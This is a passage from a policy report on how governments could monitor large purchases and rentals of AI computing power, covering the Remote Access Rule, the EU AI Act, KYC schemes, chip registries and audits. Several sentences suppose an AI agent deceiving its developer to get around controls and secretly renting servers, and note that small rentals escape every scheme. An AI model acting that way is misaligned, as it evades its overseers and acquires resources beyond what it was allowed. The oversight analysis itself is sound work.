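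The law firms' summaries also differ on whose capacity counts towards the total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies the threshold to capacity supplied to one restricted company, whereas National Law Review refers to restricted companies in the plural. If BIS intends the plural reading, an operator with ten small Chinese customers could reach the threshold even if no single customer does.

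### Suppliers must ask about the customer's customers

A server maker cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects the server maker to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. This information has to show whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls one of the data centre's customers, and the server maker must be able to produce it for BIS.

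If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. This presumption is probably the strongest part of the rule. BIS would struggle to inspect every data centre in Europe and Asia, but a data centre that won't disclose its customer list may now be unable to buy chips.

The inquiry can extend to companies that never use the chips. Holland & Knight point to a passage in the rule's preamble about a data centre customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or supplies models to one (the rule calls AI "super intelligence"). If a start-up in Singapore rents 900 H100s in Norway, trains a model and sells it to a Chinese retailer, the American server maker may need to know about that sale. But it has no contract with either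 company, and an ordinary customer file wouldn't mention the sale.

Katten advises data centres to obtain written statements of what customers will use the capacity for, including any model training, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate customers. The firm also recommends tracking the total capacity allocated to each customer group across linked sites. Operators that follow this advice will have a running total of capacity by ultimate customer, which an overseer would otherwise have to assemble from billing exports and corporate registers. But the rule gives operators a reason to follow the advice carefully only for customers with a connection to a restricted country. For an American developer renting 50,000 accelerators in Norway, a file confirming who owns the developer may be enough.

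The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts with European customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its authorisation, even though no chip has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original shipment. Chips that pass through a reseller therefore remain under the rule, although the supplier's paperwork may cover only the sale to the reseller. A supplier that ships without a licence must also notify the recipient of this requirement, and Katten says the notice must be in writing.

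In practice, BIS will see one of these diligence files when it has a reason to ask for it, because export regulations already require companies to keep transaction records for five years and hand them over on request. BIS automatically receives licence applications and filings under the rule's one notable exception, but not the diligence files. The exception covers data centres that supply restricted companies with computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. Katten recommend confirming that the exception is available before relying on it, because the preamble separately indicates that such operators will need a licence after 90 days.

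### Monthly reports and existing customers

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an article on the Legal 500 directory's website, says such a requirement applies to about 45 countries. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and no licence is needed if every recipient is on an approved list.

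In the five added countries, a recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, provided that the supplier files monthly reports. For overseeing American developers, these reports may matter more than anything else in the rule. A second article in National Law Review (2026) lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
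- the export-control classification
- the product name and stock code
- the TPP and the quantity
- the transaction date

If an American cloud company takes delivery of servers in Malaysia on 3 March 2027, the report is due on 1 April. It arrives later than the ordinary export filing, but it includes the speed of the chips, the exact product and the ultimate parent, which the export form doesn't reliably show. It also covers servers shipped from an assembler in Taiwan without passing through the United States, if they fall under US export rules. The report must identify end users, but it might not name the developer that rents the servers, because it isn't clear whether a cloud company's tenants count as end users.

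Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the operators apply, BIS will have a list of the largest existing rentals by then. They have some reason to hesitate, because applying means admitting to those rentals, and Legal 500's article notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that applies but doesn't get its licence in time. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

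### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS now claims it can regulate rented computing power, but for years it said otherwise. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. It reasoned that a cloud company doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

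The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. The law firm Freshfields summarises the bill's definition of remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) presents the bill as a response to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apparently because it believed it needed legislation.

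The best defence of the rule is that BIS is still regulating shipments of chips. BIS has long been able to require a licence based on what a buyer will do with a product, which could include renting it to a Chinese company. This argument works well for new shipments but less well for chips already installed abroad, where only the customer changes. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

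BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 provision covers chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country, and BIS says in the preamble that this "is not, and has never been limited" to the entity receiving the chips. BIS can point to the word "for" and to its May guidance (BIS 2026), which repeated that the licence duty for such companies predates the Diffusion Rule. But in May 2025, according to Mondaq, BIS warned suppliers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies because of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. That warning would have been oddly narrow if renting out most of a data centre to a Chinese company had been illegal since 2023 whatever the use. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS nevertheless advises companies that broke the 2023 provision, under its current reading,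 to disclose this voluntarily, which could give BIS several years of old rental records.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale interpret this as a sign of disagreement within the administration. A court challenge would be harder because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review. For now, companies have to treat the rule as law.

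Much of what people wrote about cloud access earlier in 2026 is therefore out of date. In January, for example, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) correctly reported that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. Papers that call foreign access to rented chips unregulated now need correcting for data centres outside the United States, but are still largely right for those inside it. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 accelerators in Virginia, though other sanctions may apply to particular customers.

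### Direct sales to China and orders at the foundry

BIS can scrutinise chips more closely when they are exported directly to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved licence applications to export H200-class chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text require the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s must therefore make checks much like those the Remote Access Rule later required elsewhere.

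Another condition caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. To check this, BIS needs to know how many units were shipped for American use, which it has few other reasons to ask. The figure would cover a whole product line and needn't name any buyer, so it wouldn't show which developer had the chips.

Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, give BIS another source of records. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on the customers of foundries and packaging companies, and the Remote Access Rule tightened them. A foundry now needs a licence, whatever the destination, to transfer certain advanced chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The foundry therefore has to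 find out who designed a chip and where that company's ultimate parent is. This matters for developers that design their own accelerators, because their first purchase record is a wafer order. However, BIS is interested in the designer's nationality, and the tightened rules do not require an approved American designer to report its plans, however many wafers it orders.

### What the European Commission can ask

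The EU's AI Act bases its reporting requirement on the model instead of the chip. A developer must notify the Commission when it uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The notice is due within two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or knows that it will. The second condition is the useful one for monitoring purchases, because a developer usually knows how much compute it plans to use long before training ends.

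According to recital 112 of the Act, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of computing resources, so the developer can know in advance that the model will pass the threshold. For example, a six-month training run on 4,000 reserved H100s, at 40 per cent utilization and about 10^15 operations per second per chip, would use roughly 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could argue that the two-week notification period began when the developer committed the capacity to that run. But a recital explains the law without creating duties, so the developer has to notify the Commission of the model, not the reservation.

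Developers must also document the computing work, training time and energy that went into a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission doubted a developer's FLOP figure, it could presumably ask the developer for the cloud bills behind that figure, but this power doesn't extend to the cloud company that issued them.

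The Act applies wherever the training takes place, as long as the developer offers the model in the EU. For a model trained in Texas, the Commission can therefore demand computing figures that no US agency routinely receives. But the Commission learns only about training. A developer could double its capacity for serving customers without passing any threshold in the Act, and research on a model it hasn't put on the market is generally exempt. The notification duty also doesn't cover a large order of accelerators that isn't tied to a particular model.

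### State laws stop short of purchases

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They don't have to report chip purchases, cloud contracts or the size of their clusters.

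An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model and ask about its business purpose. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the 2025 law left out this requirement. The incident reports might occasionally make up for the omission. A developer has to report some cases in which a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls. These could include an AI agent secretly renting servers. The state would then learn of the rental because of the deception, however little the rental cost.

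New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Like California's law, it covers safety plans and incidents and creates no general duty to report computing purchases. Illinois also has a frontier law, and an overseer there should check whether its text includes such a duty.

### Purchases that no authority routinely sees

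| Purchase | What an authority receives without asking | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| American developer buys chips from an American warehouse | Nothing about the sale | Records in a specific investigation or study |
| American developer rents capacity in the United States | Nothing from the cloud company; the EU may learn the training total | The same in the US; developer's documentation in the EU |
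| Chinese company rents capacity in the United States | Nothing under the Remote Access Rule | Records in a specific investigation |
| American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia | Monthly supplier report to BIS | Supplier's transaction records |
| Norwegian data centre buys American chips for European customers | Export filing, if the chips leave from the US | Supplier's file on the data centre's customer checks |
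| Chinese company rents more than 12 million TPP in Norway | Licence application to BIS | Supplier's and data centre's records |
| Developer buys labelled data or training environments | Nothing about the purchase | Usually only records in a specific investigation |

The biggest gap is in reporting on domestic purchases. An American developer can buy 100,000 accelerators from an American seller, install them in Texas and train a model without any federal agency receiving a report of the purchase. If it puts 1,000 of them in a data centre in Malaysia, BIS gets a report with the quantity, the TPP and the ultimate parent. The difference exists because export controls are meant to keep chips away from foreign adversaries, but it leaves the US government with the least routine information about the developers most likely to be at the frontier.

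Authorities are just as unlikely to find out when Google reassigns accelerators already in American buildings to its AI laboratory. The Commission might learn of it months later from the figure for a new model's total training compute.

Federal agencies can still obtain domestic records when they have a reason to. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to report on their partnerships, using a power that doesn't require it to accuse a company of wrongdoing. Its staff report, published a year later, described how the agreements committed developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The agency had read the kind of contracts an overseer would want to see, but it was looking for harm to competition. In the time the study took, a developer could have ordered a cluster, installed it and trained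 a model on it.

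## How to design a reporting scheme

Officials who want to question a large purchase before the chips are running need to receive procurement records routinely rather than wait for an investigation like the Federal Trade Commission's. A reporting scheme has to specify who reports, what they report, when and to whom.

Governments have mostly relied on developers' own figures for their training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that none of the EU, the UK or the US under Biden's executive order set up an independent technical way to check those figures. The main proposals therefore require someone other than the developer to report too, which gives officials a second set of figures.

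| Design | Who reports | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's notice | Developer | Large training runs | Around the time a run passes a threshold | Government |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) scheme | Compute provider | Large customers that match a risk profile | When the provider finds a match | US Commerce Department |
| Chip registry | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Each chip's serial number and owner | At manufacture and at every transfer | BIS or another registrar |
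| Provisioning audit | Compute provider | Computing work supplied to each customer | Twice a year | BIS or an accredited auditor |

Which purchases a reporting scheme detects depends on its design. For example, a registry would include a developer that buys its own chips, but a scheme that relies on reports from cloud companies would miss it because no outside provider is involved.

### Customer checks that start at a threshold

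*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the Commerce Department make cloud companies investigate any customer whose computing work reaches the scale of a frontier training run. The idea came from banks, which have to identify customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

The scheme starts with a threshold measured in total operations, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, lowering it if better methods achieved the same results with fewer operations and perhaps raising it if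 society became better at handling the risks.

The provider then keeps a running count of each customer's operations, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and Fjord Models, the invented customer in the billing example, rents 20,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilization, it reaches the threshold in about 145 days. The second warning comes on day 116, which leaves the provider four weeks to finish its checks. If Fjord rents 100,000 H100s, the provider has less than six days after the second warning.

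The running count is therefore a poor way to flag the very largest customers. Egan and Heim expect that providers will rarely need it for this, because anyone who wants thousands of GPUs has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. The provider can do its checks then. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed those checks loses access.

The count also needs a time limit. A company that rents 1,000 H100s continuously will reach 10^26 operations after almost eight years without ever having a cluster suited to frontier training. Experiments also inflate the count. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the final training run, so a customer could pass the threshold even if training its largest model used only a quarter of the threshold amount.

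In the customer check, the provider asks who owns and runs the customer, compares the answers with government registries, and asks in general terms what the capacity is for. Afterwards it watches for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project or signs of training from a customer that said it was serving a finished model.

The provider keeps most of this information in its own files, including a record of each above-threshold request that it accepted or refused. It reports only the customers that match a high-risk profile, which the government defines. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as an entry on a sanctions list, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for the leading models. The last sign would also flag any legitimate developer that was about to overtake the others. This is a drawback when screening for bad actors,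 but it probably makes the sign the most useful one on the list for an overseer who wants to know about sudden growth.

The government could also order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer that violates the scheme.

Banking history suggests that the duty to report will achieve little unless someone enforces it. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports increased sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid them.

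The scheme covers model development but not inference, although developers can now get better answers from a model by giving it more computing time. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds the same gap in the training thresholds of the EU Act and Biden's order. The scheme would also miss an AI system that rents a few GPUs on its own behalf. Egan and Heim want providers to confirm that customers are legitimate legal entities, partly to prevent this, but a check that begins at frontier scale would come much too late.

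### Four roles for a compute provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They argue that providers could do much of this work with information they already have.

As a securer, the provider protects a developer's models and data from theft. It already controls who can enter the building and who can administer the machines. Heim and colleagues consider the usual precautions adequate against opportunistic attackers if the developer also does its part, but inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. Security reveals little about purchases, but it helps keep purchase monitoring useful, because someone who steals a trained model doesn't need to buy the computing capacity to train one.

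A record keeper needs two sets of data. The first identifies the customer through names, billing addresses, payment details, IP addresses and login times. The second is billing data on the hardware and hours used. Customers can fake much of the first set, but Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult or impossible for them to alter the second. The provider will therefore know that a customer is renting 10,000 accelerators, even though a shell company may hide who that customer is.

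The verifier compares these records with the customer's claims. Billing data is enough to estimate the amount of computing work. To judge whether a job was training or inference, the provider can add measurements of power use and network traffic, which it collects to keep its machines working. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used such technical data to identify AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high, since a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

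An enforcer needs to know which accounts belong to a customer and be able to switch them off. Providers can do both, and they already suspend customers who break their terms. Stopping one model without disrupting the customer's other work is harder, because the provider normally can't see which model is running.

A government could start with record keeping, which mostly means preserving data that providers already generate, and add the more demanding roles later. The scheme is weakest when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google's data centre staff are unlikely to report Google's AI laboratory, because both benefit if the laboratory's next model is ready early. For such companies, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections and rewards, and possibly licences for the providers.

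### A registry that follows the chips

A chip registry covers companies that own their chips as well as those that rent them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central list of chip serial numbers and owners, ideally including chips that companies resell from one foreign country to another. Heim and colleagues mention a registry as a way to check that providers declare all their clusters.

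The manufacturer would register each chip's serial number, model and first owner, and each later seller would report the next transfer. Requiring buyers to confirm each transfer would help, because officials could then spot unconfirmed sales. In the earlier example of the Singapore reseller, officials would see 480 GPUs move to one company and 320 to the other.

Serial numbers on labels aren't enough to identify hardware reliably. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges that they prepared non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace servers already smuggled to China. Advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic identifier, which an inspector can use to verify a chip's identity by switching it on. Storing this identifier beside the serial number in a registry would make such substitutions much harder to hide.

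Chips also leave the registry when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would scrap around 450 a year. Such an owner would attract attention by claiming 5,000 failures in a year, but if owners didn't have to report or prove disposals, the easiest way to explain a missing chip would be to say it had broken.

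BIS could test the entries by asking an owner to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, for example to the nearest US embassy. If an owner abroad has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them, a request for 50 random chips has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of the sold chips. If the owner has sold only 100, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests as highly effective, although embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

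Existing chips are the hardest to register. A registry that covered only new chips would omit the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that companies have already bought. Owners could declare these by a deadline, but owners of smuggled chips would have a strong incentive not to. Officials could work out how many chips were missing by subtracting declared and scrapped chips from manufacturers' sales records, but they would not learn where the missing chips were.

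The registry needs more than the owner's name, even for chips that a developer owns itself. A transfer within Google might not change the legal owner, so the registry wouldn't show it. For rented chips, the registry would list CoreWeave as the owner of machines that OpenAI uses. Adding the site and the main user would help, but users can change from one day to the next. It seems more practical to use the registry to track who holds the chips and providers' records to track who uses them.

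A US registry of domestic sales would probably need a new law. BIS's powers mostly concern exports, and Heim and colleagues conclude that the Defense Production Act, which Biden's reporting rules relied on, doesn't provide for continuous information sharing and verification.

### Registries between rival governments

A national registry relies on the government running it to want accurate entries. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would worry that the other was helping its own companies hide chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes verification methods for this case, in which the likely cheater is a well-funded state.

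Each country would first declare its existing chips, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centres to count them. Monitors at the chip factories would record new ones. Security cameras, or features on the chips that report their location, would then show whether the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, but the on-chip features probably need better protection against tampering.

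Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips and partly because developers are learning to spread training over many sites. Distributed training also creates more work for inspectors, who have to visit every site if several with 5,000 chips each can train a model together.

A registry of locations doesn't show what the chips are doing, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a log of its chips' activities and let inspectors verify enough of it to rule out a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are enough for only about 4 × 10^23 operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilization. Verifying the 6.9 million without exposing the developer's secrets is hard, and Scher and Thiergart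 expect many of the methods for it to take years to develop.

Extending Egan and Heim's scheme abroad would require less trust. Countries would run their own customer checks to a common standard, under a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fail to meet them. Such a body could get allies to comply, but would be little help against a government determined to deceive it.

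### Auditing what cloud companies supply

Avellar and Grunewald propose a more modest scheme, compute provisioning audits, meant to be ready in about a year. An audit would establish how much computing work a provider supplied to each customer. They intended the audits to support a limit on what foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. No such limit existed when they were writing, but the Remote Access Rule has since created something close to one.

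The provider would collect its billing records and its logs of which machines it gave to whom, and estimate each customer's total operations. It would then check that the total agrees with the accelerator-hours on the customer's bills. Twice a year it would send the results, with the supporting records, to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit intrusion, the audits could cover only customers above a set number of GPU-hours per quarter in places where the risk of forbidden uses is high.

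A six-monthly total of GPU-hours is an unreliable check on the Remote Access Rule, because the rule limits capacity at a given moment. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for six months uses as many GPU-hours as one that rents 1,400 for three, but only the second exceeds the rule's threshold of about 758 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that total work and capacity are different measures. An audit for this rule would also have to include each customer's peak capacity.

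The reports also come too late to prevent anything. A training run from February to April would first appear in a report after the end of June. Audits are better suited to checking whether earlier statements by a provider or developer were true.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses them in export control or comparable systems. They rate their effectiveness "medium", meaning that the audits give real assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. They also call them "relatively invasive", because the auditor needs limited or remote access to the company's systems. These ratings are judgements, and no one has tested the audits on a provider. Ansari's hardware paper rates the underlying billing records "currently deployable". This is compatible with "novel" because the records already exist, but there are no auditors yet and BIS has no system for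 accrediting them.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality, and some providers sell services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. The schemes' designers reply mainly that providers don't need to see it, because chip-hours and hardware types are enough to apply a threshold and providers already have both for billing. Heim and colleagues add that European privacy law mainly protects individuals, and frontier customers are companies. This argument is mostly persuasive, but Egan and Heim's checks also collect the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of a company's key personnel and owners, who are individuals. A provider would need to store that information separately and limit who can see it.

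Trade secrets are harder to protect because usage totals are revealing. A competitor who saw a customer's usage jump from 10,000 to 60,000 accelerators in March would know roughly when to expect a new model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and already have this information about their own customers, so a report to the government reveals nothing new to them, but a report to other cloud companies would give those companies new information. A registry carries a different risk because thieves and foreign intelligence services would want a list of every large cluster and its address. Recording only the region would reduce this risk, though inspectors would have to get the exact address some other way.

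The KYC scheme should cost far less than customer checks at banks, because it would apply to a few companies that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on computing, while banks have to check millions of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. If a thorough investigation under the KYC scheme cost $200,000, it would add 0.4 per cent to a $50 million contract. The cost would become a serious objection if governments lowered the threshold far enough to include universities and start-ups. Heim and colleagues worry that heavy requirements could keep smaller providers out of the market and strengthen the largest ones.

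### Too few officials, and customers who leave

BIS struggles to do its existing work. Avellar and Grunewald describe a small budget and outdated technology, and they don't think the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027 would fully close the resource gap. For comparison, the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces banks' reporting duties, $229 million, including funding for 350 staff.

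The designs put different burdens on officials. Egan and Heim's scheme produces few reports, but someone has to interpret them, and Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to do so. A registry produces millions of simple entries that software can compare. Avellar and Grunewald would have private auditors do most of the auditing, and companies would upload documents to a platform that checks them automatically. The platform could, for instance, compare customer reports with export filings and flag any large buyer missing from the reports. Private auditors would still need supervision, especially if the companies they audit pay them.

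Any of these schemes might lead customers to move to a country without one. Egan and Heim warned that this could weaken American cloud companies and leave the US government knowing less than before. Foreign customers also have reason to distrust reports to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report on a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some of the information with the United States.

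A frontier developer can't move just anywhere to avoid reporting rules, because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips and most of those chips depend on American technology. The United States could make access to them conditional on a country's adopting similar rules. That would work as long as buyers had no good alternative, but it would also give them a reason to develop one. A customer that needs only a few hundred chips would find it much easier to leave.

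### Buying from several providers at once

Every scheme that relies on reports from individual providers has trouble detecting a customer who splits its order among several of them. In banking, this is called structuring. After US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began dividing their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, and Congress eventually made that a crime.

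Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to split a frontier training run among providers to keep each share below the reporting threshold. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers. Few companies have enough capacity, and training across so many sites is slow and complicated. But the difficulty depends on the size of the run. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would need at least eleven providers, while a run of 1.8 × 10^26 would need only two.

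Egan and Heim's early warnings make it harder to split a workload among providers. The developer in the smaller case would need four providers instead of two to avoid even the 50 per cent warning. But the warnings help only if someone compares them across providers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information as banks do under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets financial institutions voluntarily exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank registers with FinCEN and confirms that the other bank has registered too. It can then ask about a customer, and the other bank is legally protected from being sued for answering. If a bank sees payments just below the reporting threshold, it can find out whether another bank is seeing the same thing.

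In a version for cloud companies, when a customer reached the 50 per cent warning, the provider might send the customer's name, tax number and beneficial owners to the other participants. Any that recognised the customer would reply with a usage range, such as 25 to 50 per cent of the threshold. Three such replies would justify a closer look. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

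Antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing information about large customers among cloud companies, since they are competitors and could use it to fix prices or divide the market. Egan and Heim point to a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for computing power, or a law if guidance isn't enough.

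It might be simpler for every provider to report its large customers to a government office that adds up the totals. Competitors would learn nothing about one another's business, and participation would be mandatory. But the government would hold a file on every large customer, including many that had done nothing suspicious.

### Which design for which purpose

| Purpose | Most suitable design | What it would still miss |
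|---|---|---|
| Learn of a large cloud training run before it starts | KYC scheme, with checks when the customer signs the contract | Capacity the customer owns or rents elsewhere |
| Find out who holds the chips, including developers with their own | Chip registry | Who is using them, and undeclared older chips |
| Check a developer's figure for a past training run | Provisioning audit | Work on the developer's own machines |
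| Check a limit on foreign customers' capacity | Provisioning audit that includes peak capacity | Customers with hidden common owners |
| Notice an order split among several providers | Reports to one government office, or sharing between providers | Shell companies with no visible connection |
| Stop a customer's work quickly | KYC scheme with a power to suspend service | Chips the customer owns |
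| Follow growth in capacity for inference | Chip registry, with usage reports that also cover inference | How much of the capacity serves the public |
| Verify an agreement between rival states | Chip registry with inspections and factory monitoring | Chips hidden before the first count |
| Notice an AI system renting a few GPUs | None of these | Almost every such rental, because the amounts are too small |

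## How to establish who the buyer is

Every reporting scheme depends on correctly identifying the customer. Compliance staff at chip sellers and compute providers do most of this work, and they start with little more than the name on the contract.

### One order, five companies

A purchase of computing hardware can involve five parties. The contract party signs the order, the payer sends the money, the operator installs and runs the machines, and the user runs jobs on them. The beneficial owner is whoever ultimately owns or controls the buyer. A developer that buys chips for its own building may fill the first four roles.

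Suppose instead that an American server maker receives an order for 125 servers containing 1,000 H100s. Larch, a purchasing company in Singapore, signs the order, and Harbour, an Irish finance company, pays the invoice. Nordhall, a Norwegian data centre company, takes delivery and rents all the servers to Petrel, a Dutch start-up that trains AI models. A holding company called Tarn owns 55 per cent of Larch. A conglomerate called Quillon owns 60 per cent of Tarn and all of Petrel. (All the companies are invented.)

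| Role | Company | Where its name appears | What someone who looked no further would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract party | Larch | Purchase order | A small trading company wants 1,000 accelerators |
| Payer | Harbour | Bank transfer | A finance company is investing in hardware |
| Operator | Nordhall | Warehouse receipt, serial-number inventory | A data centre is expanding |
| User | Petrel | Rental contract, usage logs | A start-up has found itself a cluster |
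| Beneficial owner | Quillon | Company registers | A conglomerate has added 1,000 accelerators to its AI business |

An overseer can connect the five by following the serial numbers from the server maker's delivery note to Nordhall's inventory, then reading Nordhall's rental contract and looking up who owns Petrel and Larch. Anyone keeping a total for Quillon should include these 1,000 chips. If Quillon had its headquarters in China, the server maker would need a licence under the Remote Access Rule.

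Nothing about this arrangement is improper. Companies routinely lease equipment, outsource their purchasing and rent space in other people's buildings, so a mismatch between names is only a reason to ask for an explanation. Here, a lease agreement would explain Harbour's payment. Morrison Foerster advises banks to be most wary when the payer has no apparent commercial connection to the deal.

### The checks in order

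For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough version of the customer checks that exporters already make. The seller first collects the buyer's registered name, number and address, its ownership structure with percentage stakes, the names of its directors and executives, the intended use, and the address where the chips will go. A buyer can falsify these details, so the seller should compare them with official business registers.

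The seller then traces the shareholders upwards, company by company, until it reaches individuals, a government or a public company with no dominant shareholder. It should check who has control at each level as well as the final percentage. If votes follow shares, Quillon controls Tarn and Tarn controls Larch, even though Quillon's economic share of Larch is only 33 per cent (60 per cent of 55 per cent).

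The seller then screens the company, its owners and its directors against several US government lists. The most important for chips is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods. Others cover military end users, people who have lost their export privileges, buyers BIS couldn't verify, and targets of Treasury sanctions. Commercial software can run these searches and look for hidden corporate links, but its results depend on the quality of its data. A clean result means that none of the names the seller knows about matched a list.

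The seller also asks whether the order makes sense for the business. In a case the Justice Department announced in November 2025, the company ordering AI chips was called Janford Realtor and, according to the indictment, had no legitimate role in the chip industry. In another, prosecutors said the buyer was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips involved. A seller could easily have found either fact before shipping. Morrison Foerster also recommends checking that the customer has the power, cooling and floor space for the hardware, which are harder to fake than a business plan.

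Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing an order with the customer's business "low" in effectiveness, because a determined buyer can order through a company whose business seems to justify the purchase. The comparison may be more useful for tracking developers that aren't hiding anything. If a firm with $20 million in revenue orders $500 million of accelerators, somebody else is probably funding the order, and an overseer would want to know who.

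If a warning sign remains, the seller should hold the shipment until it has resolved the matter. It should also keep a dated record of the warning sign, who asked about it, what the customer answered, and why the seller did or didn't accept the answer, so that an investigator can later establish what the seller knew at the time.

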